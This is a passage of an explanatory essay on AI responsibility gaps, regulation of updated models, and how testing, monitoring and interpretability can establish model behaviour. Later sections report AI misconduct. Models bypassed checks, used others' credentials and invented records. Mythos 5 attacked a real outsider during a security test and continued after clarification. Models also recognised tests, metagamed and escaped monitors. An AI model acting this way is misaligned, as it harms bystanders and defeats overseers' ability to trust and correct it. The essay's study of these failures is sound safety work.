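The move from the first step to the second is weaker than it looks, because people can limit harm without predicting it in detail. A demolition firm can't predict where every brick will land, but it can close the street. The shield on the warehouse robot works the same way, and Sony could limit the robot dog's speed without knowing how it will walk. Matthias sets a stricter standard, under which a responsible person must know "the particular facts surrounding his action". If that means knowing exactly what will go wrong, the standard is too strict, because the demolition firm wouldn't be responsible for a brick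 that hit a pedestrian in a street it had left open.

Harm for which nobody is responsible also existed before learning machines. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost, as it does elsewhere through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

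### Paying for harm without being to blame

Marino and Tamburrini's main objection is to the third step. They accept that moral blame may require control, but point out that the law often makes people pay for harm they didn't control. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he overlooks this possibility.

Their examples include pet owners, and factory owners whose workers cause damage. If a dog knocks over a child, its owner may have to pay even if the dog had never done anything like it before. A court could treat the owner of a robot dog the same way. It could also make the manufacturer pay, on the old principle that whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs. Parents are a less convincing example, because the ones Marino and Tamburrini mention did do something wrong by failing to give a child adequate education, care or supervision.

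This kind of liability also gives manufacturers a reason to prevent errors they can't predict individually. If a company expects ten injuries a year and must pay €50,000 for each, it saves money if it can prevent them all for less than €500,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that. A victim may also want an admission of wrongdoing as well as a payment. So liability settles who pays, which is the practical half of Matthias's problem, but not whether anyone deserves blame.

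### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain a decision to the person it affects | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
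| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits |

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A readable model might help the doctor explain to the patient why she suspects cancer, but the car crash victim would still need compensation, which insurance could pay. For public accountability, a government might need a contract that lets outsiders inspect the company's system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise people who expect better explanations or new liability laws to solve everything. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to human reasons and suit the abilities of the people in it.

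They also point out that these gaps can appear without a machine that learns. A large bureaucracy can cause harm through many small decisions, none of them bad enough to blame the person who made it. This is a good correction to Matthias, and it means that freezing a model's weights would not close every gap.

### Answering for the decision to use the machine

People who sell a learning machine usually know that it will make errors, even if they don't know which ones, so they can answer for the risk they take in selling it.

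Matthias comes close to accepting this. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly warning of their dangers in the manual. He excuses the programmer of the lung cancer network only if its limitations are clear beforehand, and adds that society has chosen to accept the risk because it expects the benefits to outweigh it.

But he treats the warning as a separate point and says there may have been no safe alternative to the learning elevator. This is hard to believe, since the manufacturer could sell an ordinary controller or limit waiting times. The claim is more plausible for the lung cancer network, which he imagines in remote areas without an experienced pathologist. Having a human expert check every result would defeat the network's purpose there, and the alternative might be no diagnosis at all.

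People who choose to use a learning machine need to ask how bad its errors could be, as well as how often they will occur. Marino and Tamburrini note that learning theory can sometimes guarantee that a machine will rarely depart from the intended behaviour, but a rare departure could still be disastrous.

The argument from choice applies only to risks that somebody could have foreseen, at least in general terms. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code in 2023 had little reason to expect it to start saying that AI should enslave humans. A company that did the same after Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 would have much less excuse. This leaves a gap in responsibility for new kinds of failure, but the gap shrinks as people publish what went wrong.

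### Changes approved in advance in the United States

A medical device manufacturer can't decide alone which risks are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change to a device can require another review. This suits a model that stays the same, but a model that changes every month would need frequent applications.

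The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends three parts:

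- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact.

A company can't use a plan to get permission for whatever its model learns. Baumhardt explains in *Small Change* (2025) that the plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. It should also state whether the updates are automatic or manual. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the exemption applies only if the company follows the plan exactly, and that any departure requires a new submission.

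Matthias wrote that the maker of a learning machine must explicitly permit its errors. Here the maker has to describe in advance how the machine may change and what tests each new version must pass, and a regulator has to agree. Individual errors are still unpredictable, but there is a record of who accepted the risk and on what evidence.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after its release, changes don't count as substantial when the provider (usually the company that developed it) specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment and the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives examples of changes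 that can require a new assessment, such as a new software architecture or a new purpose.

The rules on errors are less specific. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, without giving a number, and as much resilience to errors as possible. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This restores some of the usefulness that Matthias thought manuals had lost with learning machines, because a manual can state how often a network is wrong even if it can't list the network's future mistakes. If a provider declares an accuracy of 95% and the system achieves only 85%, the provider is answerable for the shortfall, even though nobody could have predicted any particular mistake.

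Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

None of the requirements in Article 15 applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Start date |
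|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The original date was 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards, which companies can use to show that they comply. The European Commission had also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Parliament and the Council decided in May 2026 to keep them fully within it.

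Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment leaves unclear whether repeated retraining can together amount to a significant change in design. A manufacturer could argue that retraining changes only the weights, so a model first sold in 2027 remains exempt however much it has been retrained since. That would be odd, because the law has special rules about learning after release.

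The high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover Matthias's elevator. Under the amendment, AI used only for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency is not a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The elevator's error makes an executive miss a meeting, which endangers neither. The rules are much more likely to cover the lung cancer network, which is also the kind of product that would benefit from regular updates.

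### A diagnostic model updated every month

Suppose a company sells a network that looks for cancer cells in biopsy images. When regulators first assess it, it finds 95% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy samples. The company wants to retrain it every month on new images and release each new version as a frozen model.

Its plan could allow retraining on images from two named types of microscope, for the same patients and the same purpose. Each new version would have to find at least 95% of cancers and keep false alarms at or below 10%, on test images that the company never uses for training. The plan would also cover how pathologists confirm the right answers, who approves a release, how users learn about it, and how the company restores the old version if something goes wrong. The impact assessment would cover risks such as forgetting and explain how the tests would detect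 them.

With such a plan in place, the rules would work roughly like this:

| Change | United States | EU, once the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining as planned, all tests passed | No new submission | No new assessment |
| Retraining as planned, one test failed | The company can't release it under the plan | The company can't rely on the exemption |
| A third type of microscope | Normally a new submission | A new assessment if the change may affect compliance |
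| A different network design | Normally a new submission | A new assessment if the change may affect compliance |
| Diagnosis of another disease | A new submission | A new assessment |

The EU's exemption for systems that "continue to learn" may not cover this model, because Recital 128 describes such systems as adapting automatically, and here engineers retrain and release each version. But Article 3 of the Act also excludes changes planned in the first assessment from its general definition of a substantial modification, so the monthly releases should be exempt either way.

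The company would also have to follow the EU's separate law on medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change plans to that law. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) explains that manufacturers would agree these plans with notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before sale. These bodies would have to distinguish changes that need approval from those that don't, and might take some time to adapt their procedures and contracts.

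The company's evidence can look better than it is. Suppose the test images include 1,000 cancers, 900 from an older type of microscope and 100 from a newer one. The approved version finds 95% of each, or 950 in all. After retraining, the network finds 873 of the 900 and 80 of the 100, or 953 in all. The average has improved slightly, but the network now misses 20 cancers from the newer microscope instead of 5. The plan should therefore require a pass for each type of microscope. (The number of images each test needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect.)

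If the plan compared each month's version with the previous month's and allowed the share of cancers found to fall by half a percentage point each time, twelve updates could reduce that share from 95% to 89% without failing a test. Comparing every version with the one regulators originally assessed, or with a fixed minimum, prevents this gradual decline.

A feedback loop could be even harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer and the network finds 950 of them. If doctors examine only the patients it flags, the records will list the other 50 as healthy. Retraining on those records teaches the network to classify the 50 missed cancers as healthy. If the company also takes its test answers from the records, the network will appear to have found every cancer, because the records include only the 950 it flagged. One solution is to send pathologists a random sample of the images that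 the network classified as healthy. This doesn't require a pathologist in every remote clinic, so it would be possible even in the places Matthias had in mind.

Monitoring has to continue after each release. The EU's AI Act requires providers to have a plan for this, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. A recital in the Act describes monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health.

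Suppose an updated version then misses a patient's cancer. If the company followed the plan and the version passed every test, this may be one of the 5% of cancers that the network was expected to miss. The company and the regulator accepted that rate and can be asked to defend it. If the company skipped the separate test for the newer microscope, and the patient's image came from that microscope, the company is to blame in the ordinary sense, although nobody could have predicted which patient the omission would harm.

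## Inferring behaviour by testing from outside

The company in that example knows its network finds 95% of cancers only because somebody tested it. Matthias's third claim is that experiments are the only way to learn how such a machine behaves. People do learn most of what they know about large networks this way, so it matters how much an experiment can establish.

### A light with two buttons

In a puzzle from MIT OpenCourseWare, students must work out what is going on inside a machine with a light and two buttons, marked 0 and 1. Somebody presses the buttons in various orders for an hour. Button 1 always turns the light on or leaves it on, and button 0 always turns it off or leaves it off.

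The results fit machine A, the obvious answer, which has two internal states, off and on. They may also fit machine B, which counts how many times in a row somebody has pressed 1. After three or more 1s in a row, pressing 0 leaves the light on and sets the count back to one. Machine B has four states: off, and on with a count of one, two, or at least three.

| Buttons pressed | Light on machine A | Light on machine B |
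|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | On, off | On, off |
| 1, 1, 0 | On, on, off | On, on, off |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | On, on, on, off | On, on, on, on |

A tester who tries the last sequence can rule out machine B, but not a similar machine that counts to a thousand. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, though a large part of them can be identified.

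A limit on the number of states changes this. Suppose the tester knows that the machine has at most four states, and can reset it before each test. If the light responds as machine A's would to all 16 sequences of four presses, no sequence of presses, however long, will reveal a difference from machine A. For a limit of N states, trying all 2ᴺ sequences of N presses is enough. That is about a million sequences for 20 states and more than a thousand trillion for 50.

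The limit has to come from a source other than pressing the buttons, such as the machine's design. Harrison (1967), in *A Remark on Determining the Number of States of a Sequential Machine*, offered a way to find a machine's simplest form from outside, but only by changing what counts as an external measurement.

A frozen network that processes each input separately retains nothing from earlier inputs, so testing it on every possible input would establish how it behaves. The symmetry detector would need 64 tests. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

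Moore's theorem applies to hand-programmed machines, such as an elevator controller, as well as to machines that learn. But an engineer can read the elevator controller's program. If nobody can read the machine, the tester needs an assumption instead, usually that future inputs will resemble the tested ones.

### What a clean record supports

Given that assumption, statistics can limit how often a system fails. Suppose it fails on a share p of its uses. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a large n gives

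95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even a system that passed three million tests in a row could fail 1,000 times a day if it were used a billion times a day. That much use is realistic, since people already query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

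The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true failure rate may be zero. If one of the three million tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million. At 95% confidence, a model can still pass by luck. Among twenty models that each fail on average once in a million uses, about one would pass all three million tests.

The rule assumes that the weights don't change after testing, that somebody notices every failure, and that the tests are an independent random sample of real uses. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. For example, three million tests that consist of 1,000 questions asked 3,000 times each reveal very little about any other questions.

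Asking each question only once can miss harmful behaviour, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

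Small changes in wording can also change how often a model gives harmful answers. For one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners, Angell and colleagues estimated that a model called Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. They then had another model reword the request in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4. For the version most likely to get a harmful answer, the estimate was 19%. Testing only the original wording, even a million times, would have badly underestimated the risk from this kind of request.

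### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If simple testing takes too long, testers can make the failure more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues do this by importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, then sample answers from that version. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

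Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, and each possible harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version, which therefore answers harmfully once in 10 attempts. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. The tester counts each of these as 1/1,000, for a total of about 0.05, and divides by 500 to get the original model's rate of about 1 in 10,000. If the tester took 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

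In the experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the check used only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which give little information about probabilities far below one in 10,000, so the estimate of one in a million for Phi-4 is an extrapolation. The method also requires access to the weights, so it isn't testing purely from outside.

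Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the questions that come closest to causing a failure. They measure how likely each question is to produce the bad behaviour, even if the behaviour hasn't appeared yet, and how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. They write this highest probability as e⁻ˣ and find that x tends to follow a power law in the number of questions.

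In an invented example, suppose that x is 8 for the worst of 100 questions and 4 for the worst of 1,000. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase halves x again:

| Questions | x for the worst question | Probability of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A developer who had seen only the first 1,000 questions might think the model was fairly safe, but the forecast suggests that one question in 100,000 would succeed about a third of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. Most of the errors overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

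A factor of ten is good accuracy for a forecast of this kind, but it is still a big difference to somebody deciding whether to release a model. The largest jump Jones and colleagues tested was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 900 questions to a billion uses is more than a millionfold. They also assume that the later questions come from the same source as the earlier ones, which fails if attackers change their methods.

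For even rarer events, researchers have mostly had to work with very small models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that models of one, two and four layers would output a particular token, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method divides a rare event into steps that are each common enough to sample. If there are nine steps, and each has a one in ten chance given that the previous step occurred, the whole event has a one in a billion chance.

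Older methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method, which recombines parts of activations, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates are treated as equally bad. The method that overestimates could be better if underestimates are much worse, as they probably are for a catastrophic failure.

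### Fixed tests

Companies that release large models combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as intended, describes fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and AI agents that search for failures.

A fixed test gives each model the same tasks and scores the results by the same criteria, so it can show whether a new model avoids a known problem better or worse than the last one. OpenAI's tests for its GPT-6.2 models cover failures such as bypassing an explicit denial, hiding an obstacle from the user, exposing sensitive data, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents.

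Tests built from past failures can't show how often the problem occurs in real use. Suppose a company collects 1,000 requests that caused trouble in the past, and a new model fails on 50 of them, or 5%. If one real request in 100,000 is of this kind, such requests cause one failure in two million uses, but the company can't learn that proportion of one in 100,000 from the test.

A fixed test also can't measure failures that its designers didn't think of. In a separate post about a model that worked by itself for long periods, OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that tests meant for shorter tasks may miss the unwanted actions of such models. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after several incidents and turned those incidents into new tests. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in real use. This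 is good evidence for building tests from real failures, though such tests can only be built after the failures have happened.

A clean result on a fixed test also needs interpretation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, but two of the models often refused to do some of the work, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would have done if it had accepted the task.

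### Observing real use

Observing a model in real use lets developers estimate how often a known failure occurs, because the mix of requests is the real one. OpenAI tracks warning signs during training and monitors the models its own staff use. In one case that a test writer would be unlikely to anticipate, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

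The estimate covers only failures that a monitor can detect, among the people and tasks observed, with safeguards in place. If a safeguard blocks a harmful action, OpenAI doesn't learn what the model would have done next. OpenAI also warns that its researchers use models differently from other people.

A count of incidents doesn't give a rate unless the number of tasks is also known. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work. Twenty-seven would be a lot in 1,000 tasks and very few in a billion. OpenAI said that its incident reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

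After several incidents in which its models reached the real internet during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for more. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and the company's model Claude then reviewed them. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This is encouraging, because a search that caught only half of all serious incidents would have had a one in 16 chance of finding all four. But this reasoning works only if undiscovered incidents are as easy to spot as the known ones, which may have been discovered because they were easy to spot.

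Observation normally starts after a model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to get similar evidence earlier. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, stop each at one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts the bad replies, which gives the researchers a forecast they can check after the release.

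Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a type of bad output rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for tests that used prompts that had caused trouble before.

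The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate on average. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which engineers may be able to fix.

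Even a more realistic simulation could be too small to include rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Agents are also difficult to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the tools that agents use. Given the original records and a copy of the code, this model produced imitations that a third model could not distinguish from real responses.

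### Agents that search for failures

An auditor agent is an AI system that looks for ways to make another model misbehave. It changes the task, observes the response, and adapts its next attempt. According to OpenAI, auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

By deliberately choosing unusual situations, an auditor can establish that a failure is possible and find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use. This selection also means that the results can't be used to estimate how often failures occur. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than a verifier's proof, because it covers only the situations the auditor tried.

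AISI used an auditor to study a past failure. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts this run among nine, out of 43, in which the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations.

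Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the behaviour was more general using 100 varied scenarios in which a model has to solve a security exercise and could attack an outsider to do it. An auditor model simulated everything, so nobody was at risk. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model that didn't attack had chosen not to.

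| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
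| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's written reasoning suggests that it held back mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model does something, but here it gives a reason to test GPT-5.5 with easier attacks.

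The zeros are limited evidence too. Opus 5.5's 300 runs don't support the 1% upper limit that the 3/n rule would give, because the rule assumes independent runs and these were three runs of each of 100 scenarios. The scenarios were also chosen because they tempt a model to attack, so the results don't measure how a model behaves in ordinary use. The same is true of the 60% for Mythos 5, which was measured with safeguards off.

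### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. This assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Matthias compared testing a network to examining a person, and people also behave differently when they know an examiner is watching.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testing can underestimate its failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 ordinary uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In three million tests, it would fail about 30 times, all among the 30,000 tests it didn't recognise. The measured failure rate would be one in 100,000, which is 100 times too low.

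Models can tell many tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When simulated conversations were based on real ones, the model classified them as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations.

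A model may recognise a test when asked, yet not think about being tested while it works. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker recalls an earlier model that remarked on a possible test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. OpenAI's o3 showed stronger signs of this awareness, and some of its safety training at least doubled them. A broader measure is metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task. It became more common during some of the training that made o3 and later models more capable. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 62 to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

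None of this by itself shows that behaviour changes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of tests has already affected the results of alignment tests. This awareness can make models look worse than they are, although one would expect it to make them look better. In its December account, OpenAI reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

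OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and thinks it depends partly on how a model interprets the test. A model might treat a warning as one more obstacle in a puzzle it is supposed to solve, but obey the same warning during real work. The account gives no figures for the difference. According to the account, models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its measured rates were wrong. The surprising result also means that researchers cannot correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that the true rate is higher than the measured one.

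### Replaying the July incident

The July incident raised a similar question. Mythos 5 had described its target as part of the exercise. If it attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one, correcting the mistake should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. Long tasks don't fit in a model's context window, so the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before a harmful step and added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. They ran Mythos 5 at nine levels of clarification, 25 times each, and recorded whether it continued. Separately, they asked it directly about the situation.

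With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, this suggests that the true chance of its stopping was below about 11%. When it was explicitly instructed not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

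So the mistaken description of the target was probably not the main cause of the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the target was real, it often gave bad arguments that it was simulated, but they found no clearly bad arguments that it was real. In some answers, the model cited the date, 2026, as evidence that it was in a simulation. They suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning because it helps models complete tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

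The replay also shows why questioning a model is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in three models.

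The replay results warrant some caution because they concern a single incident and a summary is an unusual place for instructions. The replay was also a simulation, and a model could have correctly suspected this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

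Still, the researchers could separate two explanations of the same behaviour, which no number of ordinary tests could have done. They changed one part of the input and kept the rest the same, and they didn't need to read the network's weights. Matthias treated experiments mainly as a way to sample what a network has learned, but they can also show what it responds to.

The result also matters for monitoring. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. OpenAI has reported that its models make the same mistake outside tests, describing real internal work as a simulation in 0.76% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model says that nothing around it is real.

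Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Most of the newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked in the 100 scenarios, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic may have fixed much of the problem, but the researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from the models having better values and how much from their being better at guessing that they are being tested. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test won't settle this, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. In that case, the only trace may be in its activations.

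## Measuring and intervening inside the network

While a model runs, the computer holds every activation in memory. A developer with access to the weights can record the activations, change some of them, and see how the output changes. Matthias wrote about test patterns, which a tester applies from outside, and didn't consider experiments of this kind. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could look inside these models.

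A recording of the activations at one point in a large language model is a list of thousands of numbers, which is of little use by itself. Researchers have developed several ways to interpret it.

### Finding a property in the activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls it "the dumbest possible technique" and describes a hypothetical network of three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the input is about cats. If the average for other inputs is (0.2, 0, 0.15), the difference, (0.6, 0, 0.2), is the direction from other topics to cats. A new text's score is the sum of its three activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in this direction. The point halfway between the two averages scores 0.35, which can serve as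 the threshold. A text with activations (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.44, so the probe classifies it as being about cats.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers used probes, mostly between 2016 and 2019, to catalogue what activations contain, including parts of speech and sentence length. Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. A probe that recovers sentence length, for example, would work just as well if the later layers did not use that information.

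Probes also need labelled examples, which are hard to get for evaluation awareness. A researcher can label texts by whether they came from a test, but not by whether the model recognised the test. A probe trained to distinguish test texts from other texts might only detect multiple-choice formatting.

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a learned list, need no labels. Training minimises

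loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths,

where the strengths can't be negative and λ sets how much the second term counts. The first term makes the sum match the activations, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero.

The two neurons that stored French, cooking and dates as three arrows had activations (1/2, 0.87) for a French recipe. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder can learn a separate arrow for French recipes, pointing at (1/2, 0.87).

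| Features used | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French at strength 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| French and cooking, each at strength 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| French recipes at strength 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The penalty is lower for one feature than for two, so the autoencoder in this example uses a separate arrow for the combination of French and cooking, although the network represents them as two things. An autoencoder with room in its list may therefore add an entry for a combination that the model has no special way of representing.

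The lists were less tidy than researchers had hoped. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to represent "God" but could also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, which is to be expected if two autoencoders trained on the same data share only 30% of their features.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that an ordinary probe on the activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features, especially for kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The probe's better result makes sense because an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so it can lose information but not add any. Autoencoders should be more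 useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label, which this task didn't test.

Other researchers have kept using sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces another variant.

### Translating activations into words

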